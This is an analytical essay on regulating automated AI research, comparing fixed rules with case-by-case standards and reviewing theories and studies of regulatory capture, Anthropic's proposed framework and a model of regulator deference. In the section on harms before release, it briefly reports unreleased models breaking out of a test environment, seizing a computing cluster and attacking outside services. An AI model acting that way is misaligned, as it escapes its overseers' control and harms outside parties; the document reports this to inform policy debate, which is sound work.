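# Regulatory capture and case-by-case standards for automated AI research

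## Rules, standards and limits on automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. It ranges from writing code and running experiments to training a successor model from start to finish. AI companies already do a good deal of it, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 of their employees signed a letter asking the US government to support the tools needed to "pace" it. A government that wants to limit such research can write fixed rules in advance, or it can let officials decide case by case using a general test, such as whether a project poses an "unacceptable risk".

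Case-by-case judgement is attractive when the technology changes every few months, but it relies heavily on officials who know far less about the systems than the companies do. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its influence to steer regulation consistently away from the public interest and towards its own.

### How much of the work AI systems now do

Building a leading AI model takes engineering (writing the code, setting up the computers, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). AI took over the engineering first. According to *When AI builds itself*, an account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

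Anthropic also sets each new model the same exercise: take code that trains a small AI model and make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

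Research judgement has lagged behind, though less than one might expect. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, and the computing cost about $18,000. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring scheme, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

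The broadest measure so far is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026. As of August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March, and worked with people on more than 90% of it. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports these figures and adds that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

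A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then studied how staff and AI shared each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator graded the result on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. At the top grade, AI works with no human involvement. At the next grade down, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

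METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether all this makes AI improve faster, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) reports the central estimate in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*: Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice their previous pace, with about 80% of the speed-up tentatively attributed to AI assistance. It is fairly clear that progress sped up, but not by how much. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

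The most extreme form of the trend is recursive self-improvement, Anthropic's term for an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

### Why harm could start before any product exists

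Much safety law starts to apply when a company sells something. It suits automated research poorly, because the AI systems involved act on the world, or at least on the company's own computers, before any customer sees them.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes two ways automated AI research could cause harm. Faster research could produce dangerous capabilities sooner, for instance in biology or hacking, and leave less time to build defences. It could also reduce human oversight, so that a company's ability to monitor its models falls behind what the models can do. IFP also worries about power, because a company whose internal models pull far ahead of the ones it sells gains an advantage that nobody outside can match or even see.

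Some evidence supports the concern about oversight. IFP reports that in July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A law that applied only to released models would not have covered them. It was also not unusual for a company to hold back a strong model. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

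IFP cautions that existing evidence makes these risks hard to evaluate. This affects the choice of legal tool, because someone has to evaluate them and the law can require that early or late.

### What separates a rule from a standard

A rule is a legal limit whose content lawmakers fix before anyone acts, such as a numerical cap or a ban. A standard states the limit in general terms, and an official decides what it requires when applying it to a case. The best-known economic analysis of the distinction is legal scholar Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992), which uses speeding as an illustration. Under a law against driving faster than 55 miles an hour, a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. If the law forbids driving at an "excessive speed", the court must also decide what speed was excessive on that road.

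Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's content is decided. A rule settles how fast is too fast before people drive, while a standard leaves that to a court afterwards. Deciding beforehand means studying every kind of road and traffic, including situations that may never come up. A standard avoids that study, but the court then has to work out the answer in each case, as does any driver who wants to know in advance what the law allows. Rules therefore take more work to write than standards but less to apply, so rules are better when the same situation comes up often, and standards are better when situations are rare or vary a great deal.

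Whether a rule or a standard suits automated AI research better depends on what counts as a case. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, and each generation differs from the last, which favours a standard for judging models. But AI agents inside a single company take so many actions that rules suit them better. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, and according to KSL the company screened every action before it went ahead and blocked about one in 47,000. No official could weigh a billion actions one by one against a phrase like "unacceptable risk". If a government adopts that standard, someone will have to turn it into working rules, and by default the company will do it.

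Few laws are purely rules or purely standards. A standard becomes more like a rule as courts decide cases and agencies publish guidance, until companies can predict the outcome almost as well as they could under a rule. A rule can also become more like a standard. Suppose a law caps the computing power that a company may use to train a model, but lets a minister waive the cap "in the national interest". Whether a company may exceed the cap then depends on the minister's judgment in each case.

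The important factor in such cases is discretion, meaning the range of decisions an official can lawfully reach on the same facts. Standards usually allow more discretion than rules do, but finding out how much requires reading the whole law, because undefined terms can hide discretion just as effectively as waivers can.

For example, one law could forbid any AI system from training its successor without human approval, while another could forbid a company from running automated research that poses an unacceptable risk.

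The ban looks like a rule, and in simple cases it works like one. If agents start a training run without human sign-off, the company has broken the law, and an inspector can establish this from the logs without any theory of AI risk. This is true even if the new model is tiny and harmless, which illustrates the usual complaint that rules prohibit harmless conduct. Rules also miss some harmful conduct. Agents might discover a method that makes all future training ten times cheaper, and the ban would not apply because they have not trained anything.

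Three of the ban's terms are vague in harder cases. An engineer who approves a training run after reading a one-page summary written by an AI system has given "human approval" in some sense. When AI systems write nearly all the training code and choose the data, and a person starts the run, it is debatable who trained the model. A company may also say that a new model is a side project rather than a "successor". Lawmakers could define all three terms, but this would take the time and study that Kaplow describes. If they leave the terms undefined, an official will decide what they mean, and part of the rule becomes a standard.

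The duty to avoid unacceptable risk works much better for the tiny model and the ten-times-cheaper method, at least in principle, because it allows the harmless run and covers the dangerous discovery. But the official now has to work out how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be, and how much of that risk society should accept. The first two questions depend largely on tests and records that the company holds. The third is a value judgement on which two honest officials could disagree without either breaking the law.

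Under a voluntary policy, Anthropic set itself an early warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR examined how the company had applied it, with access to a private version of its risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. Even with a threshold set in advance and unusually good access, the outside reviewers could not say definitively whether the models had crossed it.

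Some proposals combine rules and standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses a plan by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for AI companies to adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training. A company would promise not to cross each limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The loss limit works like a rule, but the milestone does so only to the extent that someone can define it precisely, and oversight is much harder to measure than loss.

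### Anthropic's proposal, provision by provision

The most detailed company proposal for government limits came in June 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the reasoning in an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the company published a legislative plan alongside it. Amodei models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US agency that certifies aircraft. Advanced AI models would be tested and audited, as aeroplanes are, and the government could block or reverse a model's release if it presented "unacceptable risks" based on an outside assessment. Amodei adds that the law must protect against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

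He also explains why he does not want just a list of requirements. Anthropic has tried fixed lists in its own voluntary safety policy, he writes, and a very likely result is that unimportant requirements take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its own policy fairly quickly, but Congress cannot revise a statute that fast. Anthropic's experience illustrates Kaplow's point about the effort needed to write rules, since good rules require knowledge that nobody has yet.

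The plan, which Anthropic (2026) calls the *Advanced AI Framework*, is more cautious and much more specific than the essay. It mixes rules and standards throughout.

| Provision | What the framework asks | Rule or standard |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, plus either $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Rule |
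| Incident reports | A report to the agency within 15 days of discovery | Rule on timing; the definition of an incident is partly a standard |
| Risk reports | A public report at least every six months on each of four risks | Rule on timing, standard on content |
| Outside evaluator | Someone "sufficiently disinterested or qualified", with enough time and access | Standard, unless the agency sets licensing criteria |
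| Grounds for blocking | "A significant risk of catastrophic harm", even with safeguards in place | Standard |
| Choice of remedy | The agency "may" seek fines or a ban on further deployments, and in "extreme cases" limits on existing models | Discretion |

The trigger is about as close to a pure rule as AI law gets, because an accountant and an engineer could check it together. But the framework calls for the agency to review the criteria every year, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be better than one based on computing. That change would bring judgement into the trigger too, since someone would have to test for capabilities and interpret the results.

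For a covered company, the four risks are biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research. Automated research counts only where research "in key domains" could accelerate or amplify the other three risks, and the framework does not list those domains. Anthropic's shorter summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with Amodei's essay, says that plans for making society more resilient to loss of control and automated research are less developed than those for biology and cyberattacks. An official judging whether automated research poses a "significant" risk would therefore have less guidance than one judging a bioweapons risk.

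It is also unclear whether the blocking power covers research inside a company. The reporting duties clearly do, since risk reports must cover any "substantially riskier" models that a developer deploys internally, and outside evaluators must get access to the developer's most capable models. But the remedies apply only to deployment: fines for deploying models with inadequately controlled risks, bans on deploying further ones, and restrictions on models already deployed. The framework does not define "deployment". Since other passages refer to "internal model deployments", a court could decide that using a model for a company's own research counts. Amodei's essay suggests a narrower meaning, because it refers to blocking or reversing a model's release.

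On the narrow reading, a company could fully automate its research, report this every six months, and not be ordered to stop unless it wanted to sell the result or had broken some other duty. On the wider reading, the agency could keep a new model from doing research but could not forbid the training run that produced it. Neither reading gives the government anything like the hypothetical ban on unapproved successors. That is a large gap in a plan that names automated research as one of its four dangers, and the agency's power would depend largely on how officials read one undefined word.

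Anthropic offers lawmakers several safeguards against abuse of the agency's power, to combine as they like. They could require the agency to go to court for any remedy and to treat equally capable models alike. They could also let developers challenge its decisions through a fast-track review. Another option, "cabined discretion", would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. The violations would be missing documents, an unsuitable evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluation, and a finding of significant catastrophic risk.

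That finding has to come from the developer's own risk assessment or from the outside evaluation. Limiting officials' discretion this way would make it hard for an official to punish a company out of political spite, but it would also prevent an official who thought a model dangerous from acting if the company and its evaluator both called it safe. Under this option, either the company or an evaluator it has engaged decides what "significant" means. Anthropic recognizes that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggests ratings, random assignment and eventually a government evaluation body. These are suggestions for later, though, and the basic duty is for the developer to engage at least one qualified evaluator.

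The safeguards are also one-sided, because a developer can go to court if it thinks the agency has been too harsh, but the list gives members of the public no such option if they think the agency has been too lenient. This is understandable in a section about overreach, and the framework has other protections against leniency, including published reviews and legal protection for whistleblowers. Those protections can expose a bad decision, but they don't require anyone to change it.

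Amodei wants checks on AI companies as well as on governments, and cites past companies that grew powerful enough to capture the state, including the East India Company. But his scheme, like any built around a phrase such as "unacceptable risk", leaves someone to decide in each case what the phrase covers, and most of the evidence for that decision will come from the company with the most to lose. An official could use this discretion to favour the company, please a politician, or block research out of caution, and might stay within the law each time. Does this discretion invite capture by the companies in particular?

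## What regulatory capture is and how it is recognised

A regulator that keeps deciding in an industry's favour may be captured, but it may also be short of money, following a minister's orders, honestly mistaken, or right. Scholars have tried to tell these explanations apart since the 1950s, and have made their definitions of capture stricter over time because the early ones fitted almost any agency.

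### From ageing agencies to a three-part test

The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that agencies become captured as they age. In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) he described a life cycle of four stages. During gestation, public anger builds until lawmakers create an agency. In its youth the agency is keen but inexperienced, and it faces a well-organised industry. By maturity the public has lost interest, and the staff have settled into a routine and value good relations with the companies they oversee. In old age the agency mostly protects those companies. If Bernstein was right, strict regulation in a new AI agency's first year would be weak evidence that the agency will still be strict in its tenth.

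The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Companies may want regulation from the outset, because licences and technical limits keep competitors out. Stigler's examples included occupational licensing and state limits on truck weights.

Stigler also proposed working out a law's real purpose by looking at who gained from it. This method is weak because almost every regulation benefits somebody. For example, scholars long blamed incumbent broadcasters for a 1927 decision by the US radio regulator not to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a closer look at the record found no evidence of improper influence. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

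Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore ask for much more. On their definition, a shift towards the industry's interests counts as capture only if it happens consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

1. an account of the public interest, stated clearly enough that others could show it to be wrong;
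2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Few cases pass this test. Carpenter and Moss think the best candidate is the defunct board that controlled entry to the US airline market, but they say that even there, proof of the third point is hard to find.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) describes a 1992 lawsuit in which Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank for charging credit card late fees that she said broke California law. During the case, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a regulation that classed late fees as "interest". This helped Citibank because federal law let a bank follow the interest rules of the state where its card business was based, and Citibank's was in South Dakota, whose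 rules were more favourable to it. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

The timing looks suspicious, but capture is hard to prove. On the first point, one can argue that credit gets cheaper if banks don't have to follow fifty different sets of fee rules. On the third, Kwak accepts that the regulator may simply have believed it was reading the statute correctly. The same doubt would arise if an AI agency decided that using a model for a company's own research was not "deployment".

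Capture is especially hard to recognise in AI because people disagree about what regulation is for. Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked experts in 17 interviews which goals would serve the public, and got 14 different answers (*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, 2024). Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but experts agreed far less on innovation, competitiveness or community empowerment. Suppose an official approves a risky automated research project because it might speed up medicine. Whether someone sees this as capture or as a sensible decision could depend on whether they care more about preventing catastrophe or about innovation.

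The second point is harder to show under a standard than under a rule. If a law caps computing power and the regulator lets a company exceed the cap, anyone who knows how much the company used can see that the regulator departed from the law. If the law forbids "unacceptable risk", a critic has to work out what an impartial official would have decided on the same evidence, and much of that evidence is inside the company. So even if capture is no more common under a standard, it is probably harder to detect.

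Carpenter and Moss require proof of intent, even though they admit this will cause them to miss some real cases, because they think people currently diagnose capture far too often. That standard is sensible for a historian judging a past decision but too strict for someone designing a new agency, who needs to know where capture could occur before there is proof that it has.

### Strong and weak capture

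Stigler's followers tended to treat capture as all or nothing and to conclude that captured regulation should be abolished. Carpenter and Moss treat it as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government scrapped the regulation or replaced it entirely.

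Moss and Carpenter use arithmetic to distinguish weak capture from strong. Let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs, and *C* the loss that capture causes. In the simplest version, the regulation is worth having if *B* − *K* is above zero. Capture is weak if *B* − *K* − *C* is still above zero, and strong if it is below zero. With benefits of 100 and costs of 60, a capture loss of 25 leaves a net gain of 15, so capture is weak. A loss of 50 leaves the public 10 worse off, so capture is strong.

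So an agency can favour an industry heavily and still do more good than harm, if the regulation was valuable enough to begin with. Moss and Carpenter suspect that some weak capture is very common and strong capture quite rare. To reject a case-by-case standard for automated AI research because of capture, one would therefore have to show both that companies would skew it in their favour and that the skewed standard would do worse than the available alternatives, including a fixed rule that companies would also try to influence.

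Companies can also capture regulators for different purposes. Bernstein and Stigler worried mostly about companies using regulation to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem in recent decades has been "corrosive" capture, in which companies get regulators to weaken rules or stop enforcing them. Deregulation is a poor remedy for corrosive capture because it gives the companies what they wanted.

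### How companies influence officials

The traditional explanation for regulatory capture is material self-interest. An agency may depend on fees from the companies it oversees, companies may support legislators who then pressure the agency, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry. Outright bribes are probably rare in the United States. Threats can also work if an official expects a company to retaliate politically or in court.

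The prospect of an industry job may make officials more lenient while they are still in office, and former officials bring contacts and inside knowledge to their new employers. Wei and colleagues interviewed experts, two of whom independently named Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, as an example. He joined the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption from the EU's AI Act that would have covered the company. Another expert expected the industry to be eager to hire whoever writes the first AI rules.

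Kwak's own contribution is the idea of cultural capture, in which officials gain nothing personally and sincerely believe they are serving the public. He names three mechanisms, quoted in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. The first is identity, since regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group. The second is status, since they defer to people they consider more successful or more intelligent. The third is social relationships.

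Status looks especially relevant to AI. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that some executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside critics as out of date and say that the people who build AI aren't worried about it. An official who has never trained a large model may find that hard to answer. But no interviewee thought that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak believes financial regulators identified with Wall Street.

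Cultural capture is very hard to prove, as Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because any regulatory decision has many causes and nobody collects data on officials' social lives. It also may not meet the requirement of intent. If officials absorb an industry's outlook just by working alongside it, and no company tried to bring this about, Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture, even though the public would be no better off than if a company had intended it.

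The third channel is information. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described "information capture", in which a company exploits the duty of US agencies to consider everything people submit to them. The company can send in so much technical material that the staff struggle to assess it and other groups lack the resources to contest it. Even if every page is accurate and the officials are honest, the company gains an advantage because it is the only party able to argue about the details.

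Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) found little sign of this in public comments on AI policy. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, they examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information, using a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as individual businesses.

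This is useful but limited evidence against one version of Wagner's theory. Trade associations usually speak for industry, and they cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses did, so companies may leave the detailed argument to them. Citation counts also don't show which comments changed an agency's decision. Most importantly for a case-by-case standard, the study covers only public comments, not the company test results and records that officials would mainly rely on.

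With AI, companies withholding information may be a bigger problem than companies flooding officials with it. In nine of the 17 interviews by Wei and colleagues, experts mentioned companies that withheld important facts or released only flattering ones. Only one expert mentioned information overload.

### Four things that resemble capture

Regulators need to talk to companies, especially about technology that few other people understand. But useful advice and self-interested advice often come from the same person. In formal models, when a subject is complex enough, policy can favour the industry even though the regulator is pursuing the public interest. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with representatives of a cryptocurrency exchange, which had hired former senior officials with experience in preventing cybercrime. They gave real expert help, mixed with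 points that suited the company. Whether this was legitimate input depends largely on whether the committee had anyone else who could tell the two apart.

Regulators who lack money and skill can be as lenient as captured ones. Another interviewee described how Facebook let advertisers target housing advertisements by race, and said regulators had failed to enforce long-standing rules on technology companies, sometimes for ten years. The interviewee attributed this to enforcers who didn't understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act. If that fully explains the leniency, the remedy is a bigger budget and better staff. But if the industry had lobbied to keep the budget small, this would be indirect capture.

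Pressure on an agency to favour industry sometimes comes from politicians. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, commentators treated the US agency that oversaw offshore drilling as a textbook case of capture. Moss and Carpenter cite Christopher Carrigan's finding that much of the pro-industry pressure also came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency aims that could conflict. A president who orders an AI agency to put speed ahead of caution would be directing it openly, and voters could respond at the next election. But politicians listen to lobbyists too, so one would have to find out why the politician gave the order to tell whether it was political direction or capture.

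Honest error is the hardest of the four to rule out. Before the financial crisis that began in 2007, US regulators let the big investment banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they had. In return the regulators got new oversight powers, which they hardly used. The policy looks terrible in hindsight, but Kwak points out that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. Many economists then believed that freer markets would allocate capital more efficiently, and an official could have believed it too. Kwak finds other conduct much harder to excuse. An official who thinks a policy is wise has no need to let a bank falsify a date, yet one regulator let the bank IndyMac backdate an injection of capital, which made it look healthier than it was.

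The same approach would work for AI. If an official approved an automated research project that later went badly wrong, investigators would need to know what evidence the official had at the time and whether the agency followed its own procedures. Without a written record, they could not tell whether the official had been captured or was just unlucky.

### When companies want strict rules

Stigler's kind of capture would make AI regulation too strict, at least for some companies. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) gives a theoretical explanation of how this could happen. The first companies to succeed in a new market are also the first to gain political influence. When rivals arrive with a different technical approach, the early companies can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers then have a reason to copy the existing approach, and better ones may go untried. *Law Proofing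 the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues more broadly that laws written for new technologies tend to entrench established companies, and favours relying on general law instead.

The best-known accusation of this kind came in October 2025 from David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that SB 53, the California AI safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

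The exemption is a good answer to the charge about start-ups, since a law that doesn't apply to small companies is a poor way to shut them out. It is a weaker answer for larger rivals. One expert told Wei and colleagues that big companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Anthropic already had a voluntary safety policy, so it could benefit whatever its motives. But to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, Sacks would need to show more than a benefit and a possible motive. He would also need to show that the law was worse for the public and that Anthropic deliberately brought this about.

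Accusations of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate actors who make them are sincere, since "regulatory capture" is a convenient label for any rule a company doesn't want to follow.

Other evidence suggests that this form of capture is not the main danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, yet it finds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. It raises equal concern about doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose livelihoods AI threatens and who might press a regulator to hold AI back. In the study by Wei and colleagues, only three experts discussed AI companies using policy against competitors. One of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion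 dollars.

A case-by-case standard would give companies a new way to pursue regulatory capture. An established company could urge officials to find that a rival's research posed an unacceptable risk, and officials might struggle to tell a sincere warning from an attempt to slow a competitor.

### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke mostly to people at US research organisations and advocacy groups, along with one current and one former congressional staffer and four experts from Europe. They showed interviewees a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time.

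| Channel | What it involves | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing research through funding, computing power or jobs | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Using the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
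| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more material than they can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying official or technical work | 1 |

Agenda-setting matters a great deal for a general standard, because someone has to decide how to measure risk. Some of the experts worried that companies' voluntary safety policies were setting the terms for later regulation, and that companies were choosing the metrics officials would use to judge harm. If the agency adopted a company's own tests for dangerous automated research, that company would shape every later decision without lobbying on any of them.

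Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US AI policy. Those who feared capture mainly worried that it would lead to weak regulation or none at all. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and they excluded anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so a different group might have answered differently. In *Corrupt or Collaborative?*, a study of capture in finance published by the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, most interviewees said that the media had exaggerated the problem. The interviewees included general counsels and chief risk officers.

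In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring events and exaggerating what AI can do. They searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and counted 249 instances. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting round the law. About half the articles contained an argument for less regulation, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

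The totals depend heavily on which articles the team read. Twenty-five came from the researchers' own collection, and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around international AI summits and the EU's negotiations over its AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Moves between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. The first group can show that a mechanism exists, but it provides little evidence of how common it is.

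The labels also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately. Before they discussed their answers, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles, and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, which catches oversights but doesn't show that another pair of readers would reach the same result.

Birhane and colleagues also use "capture" much more broadly than Carpenter and Moss do. For instance, they count ignoring copyright or privacy law as capture. Breaking a law is different from influencing it, and a company may break one precisely because it failed to win over the regulator. The study's figures therefore measure reports of corporate behaviour that could lead to capture, along with some that is objectionable for other reasons. The researchers say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what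 causes it, although their conclusion treats its "breadth and depth" as established.

Interviews and press reports can establish that a meeting took place, that a former official took a job, or that a company pressed for a particular clause. Interviews are especially good for learning about conversations that leave no public trace. Neither method can show what the government would have done without the pressure. A regulator might meet a company ten times and then do what it had planned all along. The company might also have got what it wanted without a single meeting, if officials already shared its views.

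Evidence that industry influence caused a decision has to come from comparisons. Researchers can compare drafts from before and after a company intervened, or check whether officials with closer ties to an industry treat similar cases more leniently, as some statistical studies have done. These two AI studies were done when there were few enforcement decisions on general-purpose AI to compare. When the experts were interviewed in early 2024, no regulator in the United States, Britain or the EU had yet enforced a rule written for general-purpose AI.

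## The expertise gap between AI companies and regulators

A regulator can end up siding with an industry just because it doesn't know enough to disagree, even if nobody bribes or threatens its officials and the company doesn't lie. Calabria, who has held legislative and regulatory policy roles, writes in ProMarket that an extension of Stigler's theory contains almost everything one needs to understand regulation, but that it leaves out "outright ignorance" of the right policy.

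The expertise gap is the difference between what a company knows about its technology and what its regulator can find out without the company's help. A wide gap leaves an honest official with two poor choices, guessing or trusting the company.

### How honest officials come to favour industry

The political scientist Nolan McCarty (2013) begins *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* with the debate that followed the 2007 financial crisis. Some reformers wanted to break up the large banks and limit what they could sell. Their opponents thought governments would do more harm than good. A middle group wanted to leave the industry's structure alone and give regulators more power and capacity to monitor it. That group largely won, but its approach works only if officials can understand the industry.

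McCarty argues that regulators of very complex industries sometimes can't make policy that serves the public. As Moss and Carpenter summarise the argument, ambiguous information and a lack of expertise can prevent even the most benevolent regulator from doing so. Officials have to get specialised information from business, which can use that dependence to its advantage. Even then, the public may be better off than if the government had banned the activity or left it unregulated.

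The remedy for regulatory capture depends on its cause. Dividing authority among several agencies makes it harder for officials to collude with companies, but if the problem is that officials don't know enough, it spreads the few experts more thinly and makes each agency more dependent on industry. McCarty would instead give key staff training and careers that don't depend on the companies they regulate.

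McCarty later formally modeled the idea in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, an agency can learn about its subject only by monitoring how a company regulates itself. The more complex the subject, the closer the outcomes are to what the company wants. When the agency's aims differ from the company's, the company also puts less effort into regulating itself because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. Similarly, an AI company might run fewer tests for dangerous research automation if it expected officials to halt projects because of the results.

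Complexity does not always have this effect. Moss and Carpenter cite American drug regulation, where they think the information regulation generates outweighs the problem.

### A worked example

Economists have a standard way to compare a regulator that guesses with one that trusts the company. Suppose each research project has a right level of restriction between 0 (no limits) and 1 (a complete stop). The company knows the right level for its project. The regulator knows only that every level is equally likely. The company wants a level lower than the right one by an amount *b*, which measures the conflict of interest. The loss to the public is the square of the distance between the level chosen and the right level, so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

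If the regulator has to guess, its best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12. If it lets the company choose, the level is always too low by *b*, so the loss is *b*². Letting the company choose is therefore better when *b*² is less than 1/12, or when *b* is below about 0.29.

The figure of 0.29 is also the regulator's typical error when it guesses (the square root of the average squared error). So the regulator should defer as long as the company's bias is smaller than this error. If the regulator runs tests that halve its typical error, its average loss falls to 1/48, and deferring is better only while *b* is below about 0.14.

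When *b* is 0.2, a regulator that can't run its own tests does better for the public by deferring than by guessing, even though every decision comes out 0.2 too lenient and nobody in the example is corrupt. On Carpenter and Moss's definition, the agency would be captured only if the company had deliberately caused the situation, for instance by keeping the regulator ignorant. Someone who saw only the lenient decisions might well call the agency captured without knowing whether the company had done this.

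The regulator could also ask the company for advice and then make the decision itself. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that this is often worse for a decision-maker than delegating the decision to the better-informed party. Delegation is better as long as the conflict between the two is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

The regulator can believe only rough claims from an adviser with a stake in the decision. If *b* is 0.1 and the company says that the right level is 0.4, the regulator will suspect that it is really 0.5 and adjust upwards. The company will foresee this and name a lower figure, and precise claims soon become uninformative. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives formulas for how much information the company can still credibly convey. With *b* at 0.1, it can credibly say only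 whether the right level is above or below 0.7. The regulator then chooses the midpoint of the range, 0.85 or 0.35. If the right level is exactly 0.7, the company wants 0.6, which is halfway between those two responses, so it gains nothing by lying. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the regulator can't believe even this rough claim, and asking the company is no better than guessing.

There is a better arrangement if the regulator can commit itself in advance. It can fix a minimum level of restriction and let the company choose anything above that. The best minimum turns out to equal *b*. The company will choose the minimum whenever the right level is below 2*b*, and the average right level in those cases is *b*. The average losses for the four arrangements are:

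| Company's bias (*b*) | Regulator guesses | Regulator asks, then decides | Company decides | Company decides above a fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
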